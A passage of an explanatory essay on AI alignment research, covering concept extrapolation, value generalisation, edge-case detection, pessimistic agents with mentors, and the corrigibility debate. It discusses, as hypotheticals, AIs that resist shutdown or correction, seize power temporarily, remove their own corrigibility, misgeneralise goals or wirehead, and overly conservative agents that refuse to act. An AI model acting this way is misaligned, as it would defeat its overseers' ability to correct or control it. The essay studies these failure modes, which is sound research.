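It can take any value elsewhere. If n yes-or-no features always coincide in training, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, of which the agent has seen two. Even if the reward can only be 0 or 10, the number of extensions that fit is

$$2^{\,2^n - 2}$$

This number is 4 for two features, 64 for three and more than a billion for five. No agent could consider all the possibilities, so it needs some way to find the few that matter.

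Armstrong found part of an answer while working on a simple image task. Each picture showed either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of one zero or by hundreds of other such details. He explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, that new pictures without labels can narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits no longer always match, and the program should treat them as separate features. The curves within each digit still appear together, so the program can ignore the differences between them. The agent can learn from the new data which features it now has to distinguish, but not which one the label was supposed to mean.

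The formalism can also be used to compare models with different features. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and a model of atoms bouncing around can make the same predictions by averaging over the atoms. If the two models' probabilities match exactly after translation, the atomic model only adds detail. Usually they differ slightly, for instance because the gas contains several kinds of atom, and then the atomic model also corrects the gas law. This resembles de Blanc's method of translating between two corridors, though Armstrong does not offer a formula for choosing the translation. He told AXRP that his formalism might be useful only as a tool for thinking. It is so general that he can easily construct toy worlds where extrapolation works, and others where too many options remain and a wrong choice is disastrous.

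### An easy case and a hard one

A car painted a new colour is still a car. Armstrong puts this case at one end of a scale because the old concept has only one sensible extension. Temperature lies somewhere between the two ends. The old idea of hot and cold days has at least two modern extensions, the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and the neuroscientist's account of how warmth feels. Neither is a mistake, but someone who wanted to keep a room "warm" would have to choose between them if they conflicted.

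Armstrong's story about an AI chief executive is near the other end of the scale. The AI has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions, and its goal is to raise the company's share price, which it doesn't do by hacking the stock ticker. It has the company make partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, that serve their owners as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans the teddies, and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring them prestige, listen to them supportively, and run their social media accounts so well that the shareholders become more popular.

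Two concepts splinter in this story. "Good for the shareholders" used to mean a high share price, but now the share price is zero while the shareholders have something else of value. An accountant could at least try to compare the two. It is much harder to say whether making the teddies was wrong. People might compare them to pets, servants or experiments on human tissue, and each comparison suggests a different answer. Armstrong felt he needed more information, especially about whether the teddies could suffer, and that he might decide either way. He admits that a person's verdict may depend on which comparison comes to mind first. But he claims that people still reach decisions in such cases that aren't stupid, and that a very capable AI would have to do so constantly, because it would consider many plans at least as strange as this one.

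### Two classifiers and one label

An agent that extends a concept has to generate extensions that fit its training and then choose among them. Suppose a classifier learns from labelled pictures of lions on dry grass and huskies in snow. It could score perfectly by using either the animal or the background. Ordinary training produces only one of these classifiers, often the one that uses the simpler feature, and nobody finds out which until it is given a picture of a husky on dry grass.

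The developers could instead train two classifiers together. Both must classify the labelled pictures correctly, but training also rewards them for giving different answers on new, unlabelled pictures. Suppose some of the new pictures are ordinary and others are mismatched, showing lions in snow or huskies on grass. If one classifier learns to use the animal and the other the background, they agree on the ordinary pictures and disagree on the mismatched ones. A person then labels one mismatched picture. If they label a lion in snow "lion", the developers keep the classifier that uses the animal. Labelling an ordinary picture would not have helped, because both classifiers get those right.

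Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a working method. They train one neural network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(f_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the error of each head f<sub>i</sub> on the labelled pictures. In the second, I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The third keeps the overall proportions of each head's answers close to an expected distribution p(y). Without it, a head could make its answers independent of the other's by labelling every new picture a lion. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

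It may seem simpler to reward disagreement itself. But two heads that gave opposite answers to every new picture would disagree completely while using the same feature. Mutual information avoids this problem. In bits, it is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If both heads use the background, they both answer "lion" for 50 of the 100 pictures and "husky" for the other 50. Their mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they always give opposite answers. But if one head uses the animal and the other the background, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs 25 times, and the mutual information is 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.25), or 0.

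The even split in this example helps the method. If only 10 of the 100 pictures were mismatched, the animal head and the background head would have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. Training could then lower the total by making the heads disagree on some ordinary pictures too, so at least one head would rely less on the feature it should be using. The method therefore needs new data in which the features indicate different labels fairly often, but a deployed agent may have to act the first time they do.

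Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In the hardest version, every waterbird in the training set was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handled worst. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of classifiers trained independently. Applying only their choosing step to an independent pair gave 36.0%. A person's label helped little there because both classifiers had learned much the same thing.

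With four labelled examples from the new data, the method did better than two other techniques did with 128. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and one label was enough to find the better head. The researchers also showed that a person might choose between the heads without any new labels, by using a tool that highlights the part of an image each head relies on. For a single training image, the tool highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other.

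The method did less well on a standard set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it with labels for each group, but only 40.6% without them. The first method detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy in medical images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. Nobody had deliberately added two competing features to these images, so the result suggests that the method can also help with the messier differences between real institutions.

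### Aligned AI's experiments

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, began with pictures of faces. In its benchmark, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have the word "sad". An AI then gains the ability to change the text, so it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Its reward could refer to the expression or to the word, and the benchmark tests whether the AI detects that the two can differ and produces both candidate rewards. Armstrong told AXRP that his team managed this with fairly standard training methods, which he had not been sure would be possible. Aligned AI also recreated an old machine learning story about a program that was supposed to recognize tanks but had learned to recognize cloudy weather. The company's algorithm separated the presence of tanks from the darkness of the pictures.

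In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that acts. Ordinary training had produced an agent that ran to the right-hand end of each level and mostly ignored the coin. Their alternative, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned which situations in the training levels brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place and saved images from the first 50 time steps, without receiving any reward information. It used these images and its training record to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

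The researchers tried two ways of using the candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of both. For the other agent, a person could pick which of two images showed the real goal, where each image showed a situation to which one candidate gave a high score. This choice gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 time steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

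The agent with the human choice got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the ordinary agent in 59.13%. The ordinary agent beat the program that only moves and jumps right by 3.63 percentage points, and the agent with the human choice beat it by 16.20. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to fetch the coin.

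The word "Solving" in the title of Armstrong and colleagues' paper overstates the result, because the agent misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They did not report how often an agent trained from the start with the coin in random places would succeed, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the extrapolation and how much from the difficulty of the game. They also did not give an agent the same extra practice with the wrong candidate, which would have shown how much the practice itself helped. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders would find the result hard to check.

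Developers who can change the training levels have an easier remedy. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get it wherever it was. ACE is meant for cases where developers can't do this because the agent is already in a new situation and nobody there can score its actions. A kitchen robot that saw a laptop on a table, for example, would need to work out that "dirty dish" and "on the table" are different things, and ask one question before loading anything.

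### From concept extrapolation to value generalisation

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2026 in *Value Generalisation Program*, a series of posts on what he calls "value generalisation". He distinguishes three ways an AI can handle a new case. In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories unchanged. In guided generalisation, people monitor and correct it. In explicit generalisation, it can reliably extend concepts itself, so human oversight helps but is not essential. He thinks current systems generalise naively or rely on guidance, and he wants to build ones that generalise explicitly.

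Armstrong models this on how people deal with unfamiliar situations. They notice that something doesn't fit, work out which concepts are relevant, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are already good at the weighing, since they can explain what different moral theories imply about a case, but bad at the earlier steps. For example, if someone describes a loving relationship in terms that make it sound like slavery, even the best reasoning about that description will give the wrong answer.

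To illustrate this, Armstrong gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of an old story. Plato is supposed to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says that this one is small, pale and a bit stupid, so he can't be human. The model defended the fellow's humanity. It recognized the similarity to the Plato story and said that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but its answer didn't mention the possibility that the fellow was a plucked bird.

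This is one misleading question put to one model, and Armstrong did not report how people answer it. Many people would probably also assume a "fellow" is human. One commenter pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, which gave them far more information than the few words the model received. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could fix this case, but he expects such systems to fail on others. In his view, developers keep patching individual failures without giving the AI the general skill. He also conceded that both sides can see the evidence as strongly confirming what they already believe.

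Another commenter on the series gave a stronger reason for optimism. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people working out how their values apply to new problems. The commenter therefore expects a model's values to extend about as far as people's do, and the model to become uncertain where people would, unless later training spoils this. If that is right, developers may mostly need to preserve an ability that language models already have. Armstrong's reply to this kind of argument is that a model can know how people would extend a value without being motivated to extend it that way. He wants an explicit method because developers could build it into the AI's goals from the start.

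So far, the series is a plan rather than a set of results. Armstrong wants to begin with an AI that stops when it recognizes that a situation falls outside its training range in a way that matters for values. The AI would next learn to pick out the relevant concepts so that it could ask people sensible questions, and only later to extend values mostly without help. He mentions promising early work on several kinds of agent but withholds some details of his method because he thinks an AI that can extend values well will also be better at extending factual concepts, which would make it more capable and possibly more dangerous. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues for doing the research soon, while AI systems are still weak enough to control. He favours a company over an academic project because a company can keep its findings private, though this may leave other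 researchers with little to examine.

### Whether the skill is necessary and almost sufficient

Armstrong claims that the ability to extend values to new cases is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. He argues that it is necessary because nobody can define "human", "suffering" or "freedom" precisely enough to cover every possible future. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the cases where the definition is weakest, because a high score is easiest to get there.

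Armstrong argues that methods that avoid defining human values face the same difficulty. Suppose the developers only require an AI to follow the decisions of a well-informed person whom nobody has coerced. The AI has to decide which facts the person needs, such as whether to mention the possible suffering of insects, and in a strange enough situation this is itself a moral question. It also has to decide what counts as coercion. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion, but a parent may want to be told "do this now or your child will die" if it is true. Armstrong has found similar gaps in mathematical rules. One rule penalizes an AI for gaining power, but he constructed a case where the AI avoids the penalty by building a second agent.

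These arguments are convincing for an AI that acts widely and without much supervision, but weaker for limited systems. Armstrong worked for years on AIs that answer only narrow questions or have only small effects on the world, and he says such designs more or less work as long as they stay limited. The makers of a kitchen robot could avoid most hard cases by having it leave alone anything it doesn't recognize. The robot would be less useful, but it would not need a theory of how to extend "flourishing" to new cases.

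Whether value generalisation is almost sufficient for alignment depends on whether it includes being motivated by the extended values. Armstrong reasons that an AI able to extend values as well as people do would need only a short list of principles, because it would understand what they were for. But he also says that an AI may work out what people would want and then pursue something else. A perfect concept of the coin would not have changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour if its policy had still been to run right. If value generalisation includes the motivation, the claim is close to true by definition, but it leaves open how to produce that motivation. If it does not, a large part of the alignment problem remains.

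### From pictures to values

All the experiments concern features that a person can recognize at a glance, such as an animal, a background or a coin, so there is reason to doubt that a method for separating lions from snow will help with the teddies. Armstrong answers that he started from the problem of advanced AI and chose images as its simplest nontrivial version, rather than starting with image classification and working up to superintelligence. He wanted to develop a theory, much as physicists have learned from thought experiments. The work produced at least one general idea, that unlabelled data show which features no longer occur together. Filan objected in the AXRP interview that a very capable AI might raise new problems that don't arise with images. Armstrong agreed that success with images would be no reason to trust the method on such an AI, and said that he would rely on the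 theory only if it seemed solid in its own right.

A commenter who is cautiously optimistic about generating candidates pointed to a practical obstacle. A program can show someone a picture in which two features that used to occur together no longer do. But when the same happens to two abstract concepts deep inside an AGI's world-model, they may have no names and nothing a person could look at, and the commenter did not know how to write code that would ask about them.

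The right extension may also be missing from the candidates. Developers use a person's label to select whichever classifier does better, even if both are wrong. If one classifier used the background and the other used the picture's brightness, a label on a mismatched picture might eliminate one, but the developers would still not have a classifier that recognized lions.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes how a machine can misjudge a person's values. The machine watches a person move around a grid towards one of two goals and tries to infer which goal the person values more. The better goal may be reachable only through notches in the grid, and a person who doesn't take the notches into account will go to the other one. A machine that assumes the person understands the grid as it does will wrongly conclude that they prefer the goal they chose. It can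 avoid this mistake only if it also considers different ways the person might understand the grid. The study compared a program that inferred only the person's rewards with one that inferred both the rewards and the person's understanding, using twelve routes across three grids.

Armstrong agrees that generating the right candidate is one of the biggest challenges, and thinks critics pay too much attention to how an AI would choose among candidates. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that its goal is to produce such videos, and a powerful AI with that goal might fill the universe with them. He says most of the problem is solved if the AI also considers the hypothesis that its goal is to make actual people happy. He expects it to find this hypothesis fairly easily, because any good world-model contains people whose moods explain what the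 videos show. The hypothesis would fit less well than the one about videos, but far better than one about stock prices. He believes this strongly but says he has not proved it. He would also like a formula that identifies wireheading without reference to human values, so that an AI could automatically discard candidates that involve it. He puts the chance that such a formula exists at about 40%.

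The opposite problem is that far too many wrong candidates also fit. Filan used the example of Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record that reaches a new length almost every day. Suppose someone has always wanted more money in the bank. Their behaviour fits the hypothesis that they want a high balance, but nothing in the past can rule out that they want a high balance only until the blockchain reaches a length it hasn't yet reached, and a low one after that.

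Armstrong compares this to the problem of induction in science, where people also ignore hypotheses that reverse themselves for no reason. A sudden reversal has no more support than a sudden doubling, and he expects such oddities mostly to cancel out. People's other preferences don't behave this way either, and people would say they don't want them to. When Filan asked how a programmer would put this into code, Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on several criteria at once, including simplicity, the absence of unexplained reversals, and agreement with what people want their own preferences to be like. He accepts that programmers who chose these criteria would build in some of their own values, as already happens when someone writes a clickbait filter and decides that list articles are suspicious.

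### Whether an extension can be correct

A lion standing in snow has a correct label, but there may be no fact about what "flourishing" means for minds that can copy themselves or live for a million years. If there isn't, an AI can't extend the concept correctly, however skilled it is.

Armstrong does not believe in a true essence of human values that an AI could discover. He points out that without a single correct target, no theory can guarantee that alignment will succeed, but alignment also can't fail merely by missing that target. He is looking for an extension within a range that people could live with. This range excludes a great deal. For example, a universe full of videos of happy people is outside it under almost any account of happiness, even if philosophers never agree on one.

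Armstrong takes his precedents from moral history. The men who declared that all men are created equal did not intend to give women the vote, yet he sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes. Another example is legal equality, a fairly simple new principle that societies built from people's many inconsistent feelings about fairness. A storyteller can use those feelings to make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. Armstrong acknowledges that societies starting again from the same feelings might end up with a different principle, but he regards legal equality as a successful extension because it works and remains reasonably close to where it came from.

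This precedent shows that people can extend a value far beyond its first use without disaster, but it is weaker evidence that they usually do. People alive today grew up with the results, so they are likely to see the extensions that were adopted as progress and those that were rejected as mistakes. The process was also slow, and those who disagreed could argue, vote and change course. An AI might have to extend a value in an afternoon and act on it at once. Armstrong acknowledges that moral extension sometimes fails, and he thinks researchers need much more experience of when it does.

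Armstrong also thinks that human rights have been easy to extend partly by luck, because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals. Where the boundary is unclear, as with embryos, people disagree bitterly. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with somewhat different minds and social values, the concept would have been much harder to apply. Advanced technology could create many such cases. In one of Armstrong's examples, someone engineers human-like beings who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy being slaves. One person might extend "freedom" to mean that these beings should get what they want, and another might extend it to mean that nobody should create or keep such slaves. An AI that had learned the concept from both people would have two candidate extensions, and no further label from either person would settle which one was correct.

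## What to do when a value gives no clear answer

An agent may have to act before anyone has settled how its values apply to a new case. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to value helping the family, and it finds a cupboard full of things that nobody has used for a year. Clearing it out might help a lot or do serious harm. The robot has to notice when its values don't settle the matter, and it needs a rule for what to do in those cases.

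### Noticing an edge case

Byrnes uses the term "edge case" for a situation in which an agent's learned preferences and concepts break down. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor an AGI's thoughts and detect edge cases, and he suggests four possible signs:

- A thought assessor's estimate has a wide variance. For example, the assessor for "this helps the family" might put the value of clearing the cupboard anywhere between −20 and 12.
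- Thought assessors diverge in new ways. "This is helpful" might rise while "an ethical person would do this" falls.
- The reward prediction error, the bracketed term in the temporal-difference rule, keeps changing sign. It might be positive when the robot thinks about the empty shelves and negative when it thinks about the family coming home. Byrnes compares this to feeling torn.
- The world-model settles into a state that it considers very improbable, which suggests that the agent is confused.

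Each sign depends on doubt or conflict inside the agent, so all four can miss a confident error. Suppose a robot has learned to load whatever is on the table, and gives a laptop the same 10 points as a dirty plate. Its estimate has little variance, no other assessor's rating conflicts with it, the forecast stays steady, and a laptop on a table is familiar. The CoinRun agent's critic had a similar flaw, since it rated the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was in view.

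Developers could train several assessors and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but assessors that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes. For example, bird classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained independently made the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues have a method for making classifiers differ, but it needs examples of the new situation in advance.

The recent evidence from language models is about detectors of harm, so it applies only indirectly to detectors of uncertainty. An alarm with a fixed threshold can drift when the model changes. Tsatsos's probes, for example, raised more false alarms on the reasoning models. If the kitchen robot kept stopping over harmless plans, the family would soon switch the alarm off. If the alarm drifted the other way, the robot would stop asking about dangerous plans without anyone noticing.

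Confident errors matter more when an agent searches through many plans. A commenter on *Corrigibility*, a 2017 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, points out that the agent has likely overestimated the plan it rates highest. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the agent will overestimate its top-rated plan by about 3.2 points. With a million plans, it will overestimate by about 4.9 points. The commenter proposes that the agent judge each plan by a near-worst-case estimate, and be more pessimistic the more plans it searches.

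### Refusing or asking

The simplest response to an edge case is to reject the plan. When the detector fires, the AGI's code could give the plan a negative value, so that the AGI drops it. Byrnes calls such an agent conservative. It might find every plan too uncertain and do nothing, but he considers that acceptable in a first-generation AGI, as long as it isn't in charge of an emergency where doing nothing is dangerous. An AGI that is only sometimes paralysed could still invent new technology or design a safer successor.

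Doing nothing is a natural default only for an agent that distinguishes between harm it causes and harm it fails to prevent. An agent that cares only about outcomes doesn't make this distinction. Byrnes would therefore like an AGI to treat a bad event as much worse when it is the AGI's own fault, although he dislikes the blame avoidance that this attitude produces in people. He doesn't know how to train an AGI to do this reliably. The developers may only want an AGI not to deceive anyone itself, but if it watches labelled videos of one person deceiving another, it may learn to dislike deception by anyone and take drastic action to stop people deceiving each other.

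Alternatively, an outside monitor could refer the decision to people. In Byrnes's deliberately silly version, the monitor shuts the AGI down at every edge case and prints out its neural network activity. Programmers then work out what the AGI was thinking about and assign a value to the plan by hand. This would keep the AGI's possibly faulty motives from influencing the decision, but Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough to make sense of the printout.

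People use their whole intelligence to explain puzzling thoughts to each other. They model what the listener knows, choose their words accordingly and learn from misunderstandings. An AGI that wanted to ask its supervisor about an unclear case could do the same, and could learn which cases deserve a question and how the supervisor prefers to be asked. But the rule for edge cases would then be part of the motivation system it was supposed to protect. The desire to ask is also a learned concept with its own edge cases, such as when the supervisor might be drunk or dead, or when the AGI might ask a leading question.

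### Three readings of one value

Suppose the robot has found three readings of "helping the family" that fit its training: saving them work, keeping the kitchen orderly, or looking after the things they treasure. Some objects in the cupboard may be keepsakes. The robot can do its usual tidying, clear out the cupboard, or first ask which reading is right. Asking lowers its score by 1 point because it interrupts somebody. If the answer settles which reading is right, the robot then chooses the better of the other two plans.

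| Reading of "helping" | Probability | Usual tidying | Clear-out | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the family work | 0.45 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Keeping the kitchen orderly | 0.45 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Looking after what they treasure | 0.10 | 5 | −20 | 4 |
| **Expected value** | | **5** | **8.35** | **9.85** |
| **Worst case** | | **5** | **−20** | **4** |

If it can't ask, a robot that maximizes expected value clears out the cupboard, because the expected value of doing so is 8.35, compared with 5 for its usual tidying. It accepts a one-in-ten chance of throwing away something the family loves. A robot that maximizes the worst-case value does its usual tidying instead.

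When both robots can ask, the one that maximizes expected value will ask even if doing so loses it up to 2.5 points, since a free answer would raise its expected value from 8.35 to 10.85. The worst-case robot won't ask if it would lose any points by asking. In its worst case, it learns that the family treasures its keepsakes, so it tidies as usual and has lost the points for nothing. Strict pessimism therefore protects the keepsakes but keeps the robot from learning whether they need protecting.

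An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret would ask, because that regret is 1 point for asking, 7 for the usual tidying and 25 for the clear-out. So a cautious agent can still seek information, provided it counts missed opportunities as well as losses.

### When the right reading is missing

All these rules assume that one of the three readings is right. Suppose helping the family really means keeping them safe, and an unopened box in the cupboard contains an adrenaline injector for a child with a severe allergy. Clearing the cupboard is then worth −500. Since the robot hasn't thought of this reading, none of its calculations change, and the robot that maximizes expected value would still rather clear the cupboard than tidy.

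Asking can make things worse. If the robot asks the father to choose between less work, an orderly kitchen and protected keepsakes, he may say "less work" without knowing what the robot plans to do. The robot then becomes certain of a wrong reading and throws away the injector. It would do better to describe its plan and ask whether there is any reason against it, which might remind the father of the injector.

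The worst-case robot leaves the injector alone partly by luck. If a toddler has moved in and the usual tidying includes putting bleach back on a low shelf, that plan still scores 5 points under all three readings, so the robot will carry it out without asking.

A designer could give the robot a fourth entry, "some reading I have not thought of", under which a new plan might be worth −500. If the usual tidying scores 5 under that entry, giving the entry a probability of about 0.7% is enough to make the clear-out worse than tidying. But someone has to choose the penalty and the probability for a reading nobody can describe. If those numbers are too pessimistic, the robot will never try anything new.

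Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour but not about the paperclips, so asking people questions would not make it safe. The example comes from a dispute between two research groups over whether uncertainty about human preferences would make an AI safe. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that it would not. "Fully updated deference" refers to the problem that an AI that defers only to learn what people want has no reason to keep deferring once it thinks it knows.

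### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that assumes the worst but still seeks help. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions. Two readings of a value count as different world-models if they predict different rewards. The agent gives every model an initial probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models:

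$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here 𝓜<sup>β</sup> is the set of models the robot has taken, and V is the value of policy π if model ν is true. If β is 0.95, the robot has to consider all three readings, because the probabilities of the first two total only 0.90. It then does its usual tidying. If β is 0.85, the two more likely readings are enough, and the robot clears out the cupboard.

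The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well the mentor would do under those models. The mentor takes over for that step if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

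The random draw allows this agent to seek help where the strict worst-case robot would not. Rewards in this design lie between 0 and 1, so −20 becomes 0, 12 becomes 1, and the usual tidying is worth about 0.78. Suppose the robot expects its mentor to clear out the cupboard, and the random amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. In nine draws out of ten, the robot picks a reading under which the mentor would do better than 0.78, but usually by less than the random amount, so it calls the mentor about 9% of the time. If the mentor clears the cupboard and the reward is high, the robot can rule out the reading about keepsakes.

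Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model is in the agent's set, that the mentor's true policy is in a similar set, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some small positive amount. They don't assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from every mistake. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero.

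Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program could recognize within set limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The initial probability of the true world-model μ is w(μ). The proof uses a second world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. c<sub>E</sub> is the initial probability of this second model divided by w(μ). Because the two models match until E happens, no evidence before then can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the second model, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or calls the mentor.

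Designers don't have to describe E in advance. If the mentor would never hide a broken plate, a sufficiently pessimistic kitchen robot would probably never hide its first one, so it would never learn that hiding plates benefits it. But the pessimism required can be very high. With w(μ) = 0.01 and c<sub>E</sub> = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w(μ), the probability of the true model, to, say, 0.5, and a β of 0.999995 would then be enough. But designers who can't describe E can't calculate c<sub>E</sub>, so they can't tell which β they need.

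The theorem also allows the mentor to take the final step. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. At any level of pessimism, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. This fits the theorem only because, at high β, the choice that finally convinces the observer is almost always one of the mentor's flips. The guarantee may therefore offer less protection against a gradual change than against a single drastic act.

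This agent can run only with a very simple set of world-models, because the calculations would otherwise take too long. Cohen and Hutter hope that usable approximations will keep some of its properties. The agent is guaranteed to match its mentor only in the long run, with no deadline. It also tends to avoid causing unprecedented events even when they are good, so it would be unlikely to cure a disease for the first time unless its mentor took the decisive step. If the true reading of a value is missing from the agent's set of models, as with the adrenaline injector, the proof does not apply.

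### The pressure to turn caution down

If a conservative AGI gets nothing done, Byrnes expects its programmers to make it less and less conservative until it does something useful. The remaining caution might not be enough to keep it safe. In the cupboard example, a robot that follows Cohen and Hutter's worst-case rule does its usual tidying when β is 0.90 and clears out the cupboard when β is 0.89. The programmers would see a large improvement from a tiny change, but only because the change made the robot ignore the one reading that counted against the plan.

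Experience would at first support their decision, because nine times out of ten the bolder robot earns 11 or 12 points instead of 5. But if the robot faces a series of similar but independent choices, the chance that at least one has gone badly passes 50% at the seventh. By then the programmers may have installed the same setting in many homes.

Programmers have good reasons to reject extreme caution. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003), who found that always assuming the worst hurt learning agents more than it helped them. Byrnes would rather have an AGI gather information to reduce its uncertainty, while staying highly conservative about whatever remains uncertain. This requires people who can answer the AGI's questions, and the AGI probably has to want their help.

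### Whether a wish to help corrects itself

Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. Other researchers use the word more narrowly for an agent that lets people shut it down or change its goals. *Corrigibility* argues that an agent with only roughly the right preferences will help improve them. Even an agent that poorly understands what its overseer wants can tell that the overseer would like it to understand better. So it will accept corrections and try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely than it does.

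If this is right, an AI's initial values can be imperfect as long as they fall within a broad "basin of attraction", a range of preferences from which an agent moves towards better ones. Christiano compares the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

He has in mind an agent that follows its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer wants at that moment. *["Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics]* 

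A 2026 post gives lying as an example. The AGI it describes would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. The post warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

Christiano thinks the necessary predictions are easy because an agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want the off button to work or that they don't want to be misled. A smarter agent should predict this better. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term goals becomes an adversary as soon as those goals differ slightly from the overseer's.

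He cautions that his argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, so it doesn't cover edge cases well. Learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations like any other learned behaviour, and he does not consider it adequate protection against such failures. For that protection, he looks to adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a system fail.

Yudkowsky objects that powerful AGIs will care about future states of the world, and that such preferences conflict with corrigibility. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, and the same is true of almost any other goal. The conflict remains even if the AI wants whatever future its overseer wants. Such an AI might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn their preferences exactly, and then bring about the future they preferred. *Why Corrigibility is Hard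 and Important*, a 2025 restatement of the pessimistic case, adds that corrigibility is meant as a safety net for new situations and new levels of ability, and gets harder to train as AIs get smarter.

Byrnes disagrees with both of them. His reply to Yudkowsky, *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021), begins with one of Yudkowsky's examples. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. But if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, they are getting what they are paying for. An agent can therefore care about what happens along the way and still pursue its preferences competently.

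Byrnes sketches an AI that rates each plan by how well it fits two concepts, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the ratings. A plan to take power now and return it in a century would fit the second concept badly, even though people would be in control at the end. So would a plan to remove the AI's own corrigibility. If the AI averages the ratings, a plan with 100 points for paperclips and −40 for human control scores 30 and beats a plan with 20 for each. Byrnes has since suggested minimum acceptable scores or strongly diminishing returns to prevent this.

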